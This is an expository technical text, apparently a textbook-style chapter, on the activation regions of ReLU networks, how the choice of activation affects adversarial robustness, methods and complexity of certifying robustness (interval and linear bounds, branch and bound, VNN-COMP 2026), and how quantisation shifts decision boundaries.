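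Some networks have a huge number of regions. Telgarsky constructed a network that produces a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units, or 1,024 teeth from 34 units. However, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that adding a little random noise to this network's weights and biases destroyed most of the teeth. They proved that, for networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the count stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

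A line through the input space crosses into a new region only where some unit switches on or off. A unit can switch many times along the line only if its input repeatedly crosses its threshold, which requires either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. Random weights rarely have these properties, and training doesn't seem to produce them.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends the same researchers' count of regions to more dimensions. For two inputs, a network with N units should have about N²/2 regions. For one of their networks, with 96 units, that is 4,608 regions, compared with 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible on/off combinations of units. They tried to raise the number of regions by training this network to memorise random labels for random points, but the number grew only by a small factor.

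These results are less helpful for a whole image. When a network has N units and more inputs than units, the bound in the theorem is 2ᴺ, which is the number of on/off combinations of the units. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the bound for a network with 96 units is 2⁹⁶. For an individual input, the number of regions its perturbation ball can meet depends on how many units can switch within the ball. If k units can switch, the ball meets at most 2ᵏ regions.

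The ℓ2 distance to the nearest region edge is the smallest value, across all units, of the gap between a unit's input and its threshold divided by the length of the unit's gradient. In networks trained on handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick found that this distance averaged between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. For 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ball that covers every 8-bit rounding error has radius 0.055, so it usually reaches into other regions.

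They suggest this distance as a rough lower bound on the typical distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to have different classes. This argument is weak because the decision boundary can run through a region. For example, in the two-unit network, (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0) are in the same region but have different classes.

The distance is more useful when combined with the score. At (2, 0), the nearest region edge is 1.41 away, and within that distance the score can't fall below 3 − 2 × 1.41, or about 0.17. This is enough to prove that the input is robust at every radius up to 1.41, with no need to examine any other region.

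The number of regions also makes Lipschitz constants hard to calculate. In the example, the gradient is longest in the right quarter, where its length is 2, so the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 2. In a large network, finding the region with the longest gradient is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast on every case. Zhou and colleagues note that even approximating the constant is hard. Their algorithm gives reliable upper bounds for both smooth and ReLU networks, but it doesn't scale to large ones. Where a ReLU network has a corner, and so no single gradient, the algorithm uses all the gradients between those on either side.

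### What smoothing changes

*Softplus* is a smooth version of ReLU, given by φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(αt))/α. It follows ReLU more closely as α increases. In the two-unit network with b = 1 and α = 10, the boundary crosses the x₁ axis at 0.4993 instead of 0.5. It also rounds off ReLU's corner at (0.5, 0.5), passing about 0.04 from it. With α = 1 and the same weights, the boundary is much further left and crosses the axis at −0.43.

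A smooth boundary doesn't break up into flat pieces that a program could check one by one. But the gradient of the score now changes gradually, which limits how wrong the linear formula can be. If the gradient of a score difference g changes by at most β per unit of input, then for any x′ within ε of x,

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖ε − βε²/2,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient at x. For the two-unit network with α = 10, β is 5. The input (0, 1.1) has margin 0.1 and is 0.071 from the boundary. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant guarantees a radius of 0.05, while this inequality guarantees 0.064. Further from the boundary, the ε² term dominates and the inequality does worse. At (2, 0), it guarantees only 0.77 of the true distance of 1.5.

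ReLU has no finite β because the gradient jumps from (2, 0) to (1, 1) when an input crosses the line h₂ = 0, however short the step.

### The cost of a sharp threshold

With a step or staircase activation, the score is constant between jumps. In the step network with b = 1.5, the margin is 0.5 at both (2, 0) and (0.01, 0), although the first point is 1.41 from the boundary and the second is 0.007 from it. Within the cone, the margin therefore does not indicate distance from the boundary. The score has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction to ordinary training or, as with rounded inputs, to attacks that follow gradients.

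Step activations make the boundary easier to locate. If every hidden unit is a step, the later layers receive only the first layer's zeros and ones, so the output cannot change unless a first-layer unit crosses its threshold. The boundary therefore lies on the first layer's thresholds, however deep the network is. An input's distance to the nearest of these thresholds is a lower bound on its distance to the boundary, and the formula for a linear classifier gives that lower bound.

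At (2, 0) in the step network, this bound is 1.41, which is the true distance. With the four-level staircase and b = 1, the true distance is 1.5, but the bound is 0.71 because each unit has three thresholds. A wide first layer with many levels has so many thresholds that some are likely to be very close to any input.

A ReLU network can imitate a step with two units:

(ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − δ))/δ.

This function is 0 up to t = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at t = δ, and stays at 1 after that. The slope of the rise is 1/δ, so making the rise ten times narrower also makes the output ten times more sensitive to small changes in t there.

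If we replace both steps in the example with ramps of width 0.1 and keep b at 1.5, the boundary moves by about 0.04, and (2, 0) is 1.38 from it. But the Lipschitz constant is now 20, so the guaranteed radius, which is the margin of 0.5 divided by this constant, is only 0.025. With ramps of width 0.01, it falls to 0.0025. A local bound on the slope would recover most of the true distance at (2, 0), but it would help much less for an input on or near a ramp.

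In *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022) used the same ramp to show how well ReLU networks can approximate a classifier that jumps. A continuous function can't stay close to a jump on both sides, so they measured error as the probability that the network and the classifier differ on an input. For a broad family of boundaries and evenly spread inputs, the error of a network with about N units can shrink like 1/√N. The largest weights in their construction grow like √N, so halving the error takes about four times as many units and weights about twice as large. They also proved that no such rate is possible for arbitrary distributions of inputs, because the inputs could all be concentrated near the boundary.

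### Why some networks sort

Some designs keep the Lipschitz constant small by ensuring that no layer amplifies a change in its input. ReLU works poorly under this restriction. A unit that is off blocks the change, so the network's slope often falls well below the limit, and the margin grows more slowly than the distance to the boundary.

The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is within the limit, but a restricted ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent it. All the units that carry the signal must be on to reach a slope of 1, and some of them must switch off for the function to turn around at zero. The best such a network can do is |x|/2, and a classifier built from that would guarantee only half the radius that the limit allows.

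Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed *sorting activations* in 2019 to avoid this loss. The activation sorts values in groups instead of changing each one separately. For example, it turns the pair (3, 5) into (5, 3) and leaves (5, 3) unchanged. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the size of small changes, but it isn't linear, because the rearrangement depends on the input. To obtain |x|, the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, the activation sorts them, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2.

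Sorting also solves the problem with the cone. Divide h₁ and h₂ by √2, so that the first layer preserves lengths, then sort them and use the smaller as the score. This score is positive exactly when both units are positive, so class 1 is the same cone that the step network produced. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and at (2, 0) its margin is 1.41, which is the true distance to the boundary. The ramps gave nearly the same boundary, but the guaranteed radius was 0.025. **Two networks can therefore draw almost the same boundary and still differ greatly in how much they let us prove about it.**

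### Far from the training data

The activation also affects scores far from the boundary. Many systems convert the scores into a *confidence* for each class by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the two-unit ReLU network with b = 1, the confidence in class 1 is 95% at (2, 0) and almost exactly 100% at (20, 0), even if no training example was near that point.

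Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction for ReLU networks. An input that moves away from the origin along a straight line eventually enters an activation region and stays in it. The scores there are linear, so the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same slope in any region. The two-unit network breaks this condition in the left quarter, where both scores are constant, so its confidence in class 0 is 73% at any distance. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks the condition.

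For such networks, a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs can't catch these cases. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues still trained image classifiers to have low confidence on noise. They altered each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, then penalised that confidence. This greatly reduced confidence on unrelated images, with similar test error on the original task.

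Smoothing the activation alone wouldn't prevent the problem in the two-unit network, since softplus approaches ReLU for large inputs. A step activation limits confidence to 62% in class 1 and 82% in class 0 when b = 1.5, but confidence in class 1 is the same right next to the boundary as far away from it.

### Do smooth activations help adversarial training?

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) reported in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that replacing ReLU made ResNet-50 much more accurate under attack. They trained the network on ImageNet with adversarial examples, then measured its accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU, 38.7% with Softplus (α = 10) and 42.3% with *Swish* (also called SiLU), which multiplies its input t by 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

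In the most informative experiment, the network kept ReLU but training used the slope of softplus to calculate gradients. This alone raised accuracy under attack from 33.0% to 36.9%. The finished network's boundary was still made of flat pieces, so this gain came from better training, not a smoother boundary. The substitute slope helped both in finding adversarial examples and in updating the weights. Simply training the ReLU network for twice as long lowered accuracy under attack by 1.8 points.

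*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. With a smooth activation, small changes in the weights or the input cause only small changes in the gradient. With ReLU, the bound on the gradient's change includes a constant that doesn't shrink with those changes, because ReLU has a corner at zero. The loss surface is therefore less smooth during training.

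More recent results are less favourable to smoothness in general. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several activations and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. The second derivative measures how quickly an activation's slope changes, so it is larger for sharper bends.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
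|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.362 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Sharpened Swish | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Swish, the best choice in the ImageNet experiments, did worse than ReLU here. Sharpening its bend by a factor of 14 made it the best in the table. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was highest when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two network designs, three versions of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each setting only once, so the 0.3-point gap between ReLU and GELU means little, but the pattern is stronger evidence because it recurred across settings.

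Their explanation is less convincing than the pattern. They argue that too gentle a bend makes the network nearly linear, while too sharp a bend makes the training error change abruptly as the weights change. But among the standard smooth activations, ELU has the sharpest bend and the worst result. On ImageNet, softplus with α = 10 has a sharper bend than Swish (2.5 versus 0.5) and did worse. They also measured the abruptness on networks trained ordinarily rather than adversarially.

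Sharpening doesn't give the network any new boundaries either. A sharpened Swish unit gives the same output as an ordinary one whose incoming weights and bias are 14 times larger and whose outgoing weights are 14 times smaller, so rescaling the weights converts a network from one to the other without changing its boundary. The benefit must come from how training proceeds from the usual starting weights, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that better gradients help even when the network keeps ReLU.

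Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) favour ReLU in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. They compared eleven activations on CIFAR-10, using three strengths of adversarial training and two learning-rate schedules. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU on either unaltered or attacked images, but none beat it on both. This comparison is weaker evidence about robustness than the other two because it used a one-step attack, which misses many adversarial examples that the repeated steps of PGD or AutoAttack would find.

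Changing the activation without adversarial training seems to achieve much less. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tested this on networks that rate image quality, which return a number instead of a class. Replacing every ReLU with a smoother function made the networks more robust, but sometimes made their ratings match people's less closely. The protection was weak unless the networks were also trained to resist attacks.

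## How can one prove that no nearby input changes the class?

A successful attack proves that an input is not robust. If an attack fails, the input may still not be robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. To prove an input robust at ε, we need an argument that covers all of the infinitely many inputs in its perturbation ball. A *verifier* is a program that looks for such an argument, and when it reports finding one, its output is called a *certificate*.

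Let c be the class of an input x. For each rival class j, the margin is the score of c minus the score of j. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines the verification problem as finding the sign of the smallest margin over all rivals and all inputs in the perturbation ball of radius ε. If it is positive, x is robust at ε. If it is negative, some input in the ball gets a different class.

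A verifier is *sound* if it certifies only robust inputs, and *complete* if it certifies every robust input. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that never issues a certificate is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Researchers usually insist on soundness and give up completeness when they need speed.

The impossibility results for classifying real inputs don't rule out a verifier with both properties, because a verifier receives x, ε and the weights as exact fractions rather than as a list of approximations. For a ReLU network and an ℓ∞ ball, it could in principle solve a linear optimisation problem in every activation region. The methods below treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, so they don't cover rounding errors or networks with quantised weights or activations.

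### Interval bounds

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) replaces each input and activation in the network with a range. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b, and each entry of z lies in a known range. Let μ be the vector of midpoints and r the vector of half-widths. The output ranges have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to the two ends of a range to get the new range. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

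With b = 1, the two-unit ReLU network from the previous section has hidden units that compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The score of class 1 is ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) − 1, and the score of class 0 is zero. The input (1, 0) has class 1 with margin 1. In its ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3, so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0.4, 1.6]. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 1 gives a range of [−0.2, 2.2] for the score. This range includes negative numbers, so IBP can't certify the input.

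The input is in fact robust. Both units are on throughout the ball, so the score is 2x₁ − 1, which lies in [0.4, 1.6]. A score of −0.2 would require both hidden units to equal 0.4 at the same point, but h₁ is 0.4 only at (0.7, −0.3) and h₂ only at (0.7, 0.3). IBP treats the two units as if they could vary independently, although they share the same inputs, so it certifies (1, 0) only at radii below 0.25, half the true ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 to the decision boundary.

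### Linear bounds

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of the shared inputs. Methods such as CROWN start with the score and work backwards, replacing each unit with a linear expression in the units before it, until only the inputs are left. In the example, both units are certainly on, so ReLU(h₁) is h₁ and ReLU(h₂) is h₂. The score becomes

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1.

The x₂ terms cancel. As with a linear classifier, the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball lowers the score by ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, so the exact minimum score is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4.

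The method becomes approximate when a unit could be either on or off within the ball. Suppose its input h lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. No single linear expression equals ReLU(h) over this range, but two straight lines enclose it:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. To get a lower bound on the score, the verifier uses the lower line for units with a positive coefficient and the upper line for those with a negative one.

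The choice of α can decide whether the proof succeeds. For the input (2, 0) with ℓ∞ radius 1.2, both hidden units range from −0.4 to 4.4. With α = 0, the lower bound on the score is −1, so the proof fails. With α = 1, the bound is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is positive and equals the true minimum. In a large network, each uncertain unit can have its own slope, and α-CROWN, a version of CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid lower bound, so the search can stop at any time.

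### Splitting the uncertain units

Sometimes no choice of slope is enough to certify an input. The origin (0, 0) has class 0, because the score of class 1 there is −1. To certify it at ℓ∞ radius 0.4, we must show that the score of class 1 stays below zero. Both hidden units range from −0.8 to 0.8, so the upper line for each is 0.5h + 0.4. The sum of the two lines, minus 1, is x₁ − 0.2. This bound can reach 0.2, so it fails to certify the origin, even though the true maximum of the score is −0.2.

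*Branch and bound* closes this gap by considering the two states of an uncertain unit separately. The unit outputs exactly h when it is on and exactly zero when it is off, so neither case needs an approximation for that unit.

| Case | Upper bound on the score of class 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.2 | split unit 1 |
| Unit 1 off | −0.2 | proved |
| Unit 1 on | 0.2 | split unit 2 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | −0.2 | proved |
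| Both units on | −0.2 | proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole ball, so the origin is robust at 0.4. The verifier did not have to split unit 2 in the case where unit 1 was off.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the general procedure in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier takes a case from a queue, calculates a bound, and discards the case if the bound proves it robust. Otherwise, it splits the case on another uncertain unit and adds the two resulting cases to the queue. If the queue empties, the input is robust. If the bound still fails when every unit in a case has a fixed state, a nearby input does change the class, because the network is linear there. This last step requires the verifier to account for the part of the ball that each case excludes. The example worked without this, but larger networks generally need it, and an extension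 called β-CROWN builds these restrictions into the linear bounds.

With k uncertain units, there could be 2ᵏ cases, but good bounds usually let a verifier settle most of them early. For five networks that classify handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases. They also found that bounds nearly always improve with each split, so a verifier can split several units at once and return to the skipped cases only if necessary. This reduced the average running time by 17–30%.

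*Mixed-integer programming* hands the same search to a general-purpose solver. It gives each uncertain unit a variable a, which must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and describes the unit's output z by four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ ua, z ≤ h − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces it to be h. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, z can be anywhere between ReLU and its upper line, so the first bound at the origin is again 0.2. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, as branch and bound does. Tighter values of l and u lower the upper line and improve the bounds, so verifiers often calculate them with α-CROWN first.

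With a larger perturbation ball, more units could be either on or off, and the time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the number of such units. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) saved time by verifying several inputs together. They grouped inputs that switch on similar sets of units, followed each one separately through the early layers, and then analysed the group jointly. If the joint proof failed, they removed a suspect input and continued with the rest. On networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average time for a set of inputs from 13 hours to 5.

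### Why exact verification is hard

Probably no method is both exact and fast on every ReLU network. Deciding whether any input in a given region gives a ReLU network an output in a given set is *NP-complete*, which means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the result to Katz et al. (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021).

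One can see why by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and at least one must hold. Deciding whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause is NP-complete.

Wurm gives a ReLU network that takes one number per variable and evaluates the puzzle in three steps:

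1. For a variable with input z, it computes 2(z − 1/2) for "true" and 2(1/2 − z) for "false", with each result limited to the range from 0 to 1.
2. For each clause, it adds the values of the three conditions and limits the sum to 1.
3. It adds up the clauses.

If all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives an output at least as large, so no input can give an output above the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied at once.

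This becomes a robustness question if the output is the score of one class and the constant m − 1/2 is the score of a second class. At the input where every number is 1/2, the output is zero, so the classifier picks the second class. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around this input contains every assignment. The class therefore changes somewhere in the ball exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 1,201 units.

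One misclassified neighbour proves that an input is not robust, and anyone can check this by running the network, but there may be no short proof that an input is robust. Confirming robustness is called co-NP-complete for this reason. Branch and bound fits this pattern, since its certificate must cover every case.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to verify. But Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks is fast on average, even when a small random error is added to every weight.

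Narrow layers don't make verification easy either. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that it is still NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer. They also studied systems that apply the same network repeatedly, such as a controller that adjusts a machine at every time step. Deciding whether such a system can reach an unsafe state within T steps is NP-complete if we measure the difficulty relative to T, and exponentially harder if we measure it relative to the number of digits in T. With no limit on the number of steps, no program can decide this in every case, because a network with four units per layer can simulate any computer program when applied repeatedly.

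For smooth activations, an exact verifier may not exist. Sigmoid and tanh use the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether a program could decide every statement about real numbers involving addition, multiplication and eˣ, and the question is still open. In 2023, Isac and co-workers linked the verification of networks with sigmoid-type activations to this question. Bournez and colleagues avoid the difficulty by allowing a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "unsafe" if some output comes within δ of the unsafe set, and "safe" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. The problem with this tolerance is NP-complete for all common smooth activations, even with six units per layer, so it is about as hard as verification for ReLU.

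Wurm also identified questions that are harder than robustness. One is whether a network has a hidden trigger, a fixed pattern that makes the network give the attacker's chosen result on every input. When the trigger's values come from a finite set, this problem is one level above robustness in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. Unless that hierarchy collapses, a verifier can't solve it with a manageable number of robustness checks.

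Another question is whether a fault in the stored weights could cause a dangerous output. Ordinary verification multiplies unknown inputs by known weights, so the equations within each activation region are linear. If the weights are unknown too, the equations contain products of unknowns. Wurm proved that verification then becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks with only linear activations, which are easy to verify when the weights are known.

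### Training a network to be verifiable

Because verification depends so much on the network, researchers train networks to be easier to verify. Ordinary training minimises a *loss*, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct classes. For two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the correct class's score minus the other's. *Certified training* instead minimises an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation ball.

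At (1, 0) in the two-unit network, with class 1 as the correct class, g is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Within ℓ∞ radius 0.3, g can fall to 0.4, so the largest loss is 0.51. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.2 on g, and therefore an upper bound of 0.80 on the loss. Adversarial training uses the loss that an attack finds, which is at most 0.51 and may be lower, while certified training uses the IBP bound, which overestimates the largest loss.

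Minimising the interval bound favours weights for which the intervals are accurate. For example, a network with the score 2ReLU(x₁) − 1 has no cancelling terms, and IBP gives it the exact lower bound of 0.4 at (1, 0). But its boundary is the line x₁ = 0.5, without the two diagonals of the original network's boundary. If the correct boundary includes those diagonals, the new network is easier to verify but less accurate.

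Training with tighter linear bounds tends to produce worse networks than training with loose intervals. One explanation from earlier work is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

The leading methods combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss on adversarial examples. SABR calculates intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example, so its loss is no longer a true upper bound. The certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network on adversarial examples. It then trains a second network to match the teacher's confidences even when the second network's inputs have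 been adversarially perturbed, while also minimising the interval bound.

Certifiability came with lower accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the teacher network was 88.67% accurate and the certifiable network 79.21%. At 8/255, the figures were 73.55% and 53.69%.

Melis and colleagues list the teachers' certified accuracy as about zero, because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish this, since ten failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The failures also don't show that the teachers are fragile. At 2/255, 72.41% of the test images withstood AutoAttack, though nobody knows how many of those are robust.

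### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a given radius. The table shows recent results for CIFAR-10. The MTL-IBP results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The other results come from Melis and colleagues, who took the IBP and SortNet figures from earlier work.

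| Method | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| MTL-IBP, 7 layers | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| MTL-IBP, 7 wider layers | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, 7 layers | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| MTL-IBP, 7 wider layers | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
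| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |

SortNet is not a ReLU network. Its design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, an approach that a later section covers.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier's time limit as well as on the network. At 2/255, the verifier proved that 60.28% of images were both correctly classified and robust for the wider MTL-IBP network, and 66.04% for the narrower one. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on another 14.33% for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. The true shares could therefore be as high as 74.61% and 72.62%, respectively, so the wider network may well be the more robust.

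At a radius of 8/255, newer methods have mostly improved ordinary accuracy. AD-CERT certifies only about half a percentage point more images than plain IBP, but is five points more accurate on unaltered ones. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods at a single setting is misleading, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. When they tuned several methods across the whole range of trade-offs, they found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. SABR generally did best at high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

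The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, about 33 points above the highest certified accuracy in the table. Most of this gap comes from differences between the networks, including the sacrifices certified training requires to make a network verifiable. Weak proofs account for very little of it, because AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one point above its certified accuracy, so the verifier proves robustness for nearly every image that withstands the attack.

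### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and branch and bound described above, and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%.

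That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems, as its results on four of the groups show.

| Problems | Networks | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 units, 5 inputs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small images (three datasets) | 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
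| Networks with certified training | 7-layer convolutional networks | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The organisers and contributors chose many of these problems for their difficulty. The CIFAR-100 group excludes images that basic CROWN can certify, and the last group includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. The results therefore don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary inputs.

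SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither finds a proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison isn't exact, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It uses mostly the same techniques as α,β-CROWN, including its own branch-and-bound search.

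The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but it came with only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their contributors had reduced the number of layers so that the networks could be verified, and the networks classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

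Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. To catch such errors, the competition includes networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much like Wurm's, and others with hidden counterexamples that attacks rarely find. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for claims that an input is robust. They hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

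## What changes when the network itself is quantised?

Quantising a network's weights and activations moves its decision boundary, so some inputs change class and proofs about the original network may no longer hold. The verifiers described so far treat these values as exact real numbers, but networks in phones and cars often run on small whole numbers to save memory and energy. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a standard 32-bit one. Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

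### From real weights to small integers

To quantise a weight, we choose a step size, called the scale, divide the weight by it and round the result to an integer. If that integer is too large or too small for the format, we clip it to the nearest value that fits. The computer stores the resulting integer, and the quantised weight is that integer times the scale.

A signed 4-bit format holds the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so with a scale of 1/4 it can represent values from −2 to 1.75. Suppose a linear classifier gives class A the score 0.6x₁ + 1.9x₂ − 1 and class B the score zero.

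| | Original value | Divided by 1/4 | Stored integer | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of x₁ | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight of x₂ | 1.9 | 7.6 | 7 (clipped from 8) | 1.75 |
| Constant | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

The input (0.9, 0.3) has a score of 0.11, so it belongs to class A. With the quantised weights its score is −0.025, which puts it in class B.

If the layer's inputs are quantised too, 0.9 becomes the integer 4 and 0.3 becomes 1. The hardware computes 2 × 4 + 7 × 1 = 15. This sum is in sixteenths, because each product multiplies two numbers measured in quarters. To get back to quarters, the hardware divides by 4 and drops the fraction, which leaves 3. Adding the constant gives −1, which represents a score of −0.25.

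A hidden unit also clips its result to between zero and some maximum. Clipping at zero has the same effect as ReLU, and rounding turns the sloping part of ReLU into steps.

### Which inputs change class?

In the example, quantising only the weights moves the boundary from 0.6x₁ + 1.9x₂ = 1 to 0.5x₁ + 1.75x₂ = 1. Only inputs between these two lines change class. If both coordinates range from 0 to 1, the strip between the lines covers 6.0% of the square, and every input in it changes from A to B.

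With 8 bits and a scale of 1/64, the weights become 0.59375 and 1.90625. The new boundary crosses the old one, and only about 0.11% of the square changes class: about 0.08% from A to B and 0.03% from B to A.

As with rounding errors in the scores, an input keeps its class if its margin exceeds 2δ, where δ is the most that quantisation moves any score. In the 4-bit example, A's score moves by at most 0.25 and B's doesn't move, so only inputs with a margin of 0.25 or less might change class. They make up 26% of the square, over four times the share that actually changes.

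Test accuracy can hide these changes. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right, and quantisation makes 100 of its correct answers wrong and 100 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 90%, but at least 200 answers have changed, and more if any images moved from one wrong class to another. To count the changed answers, we have to compare the original and quantised networks image by image.

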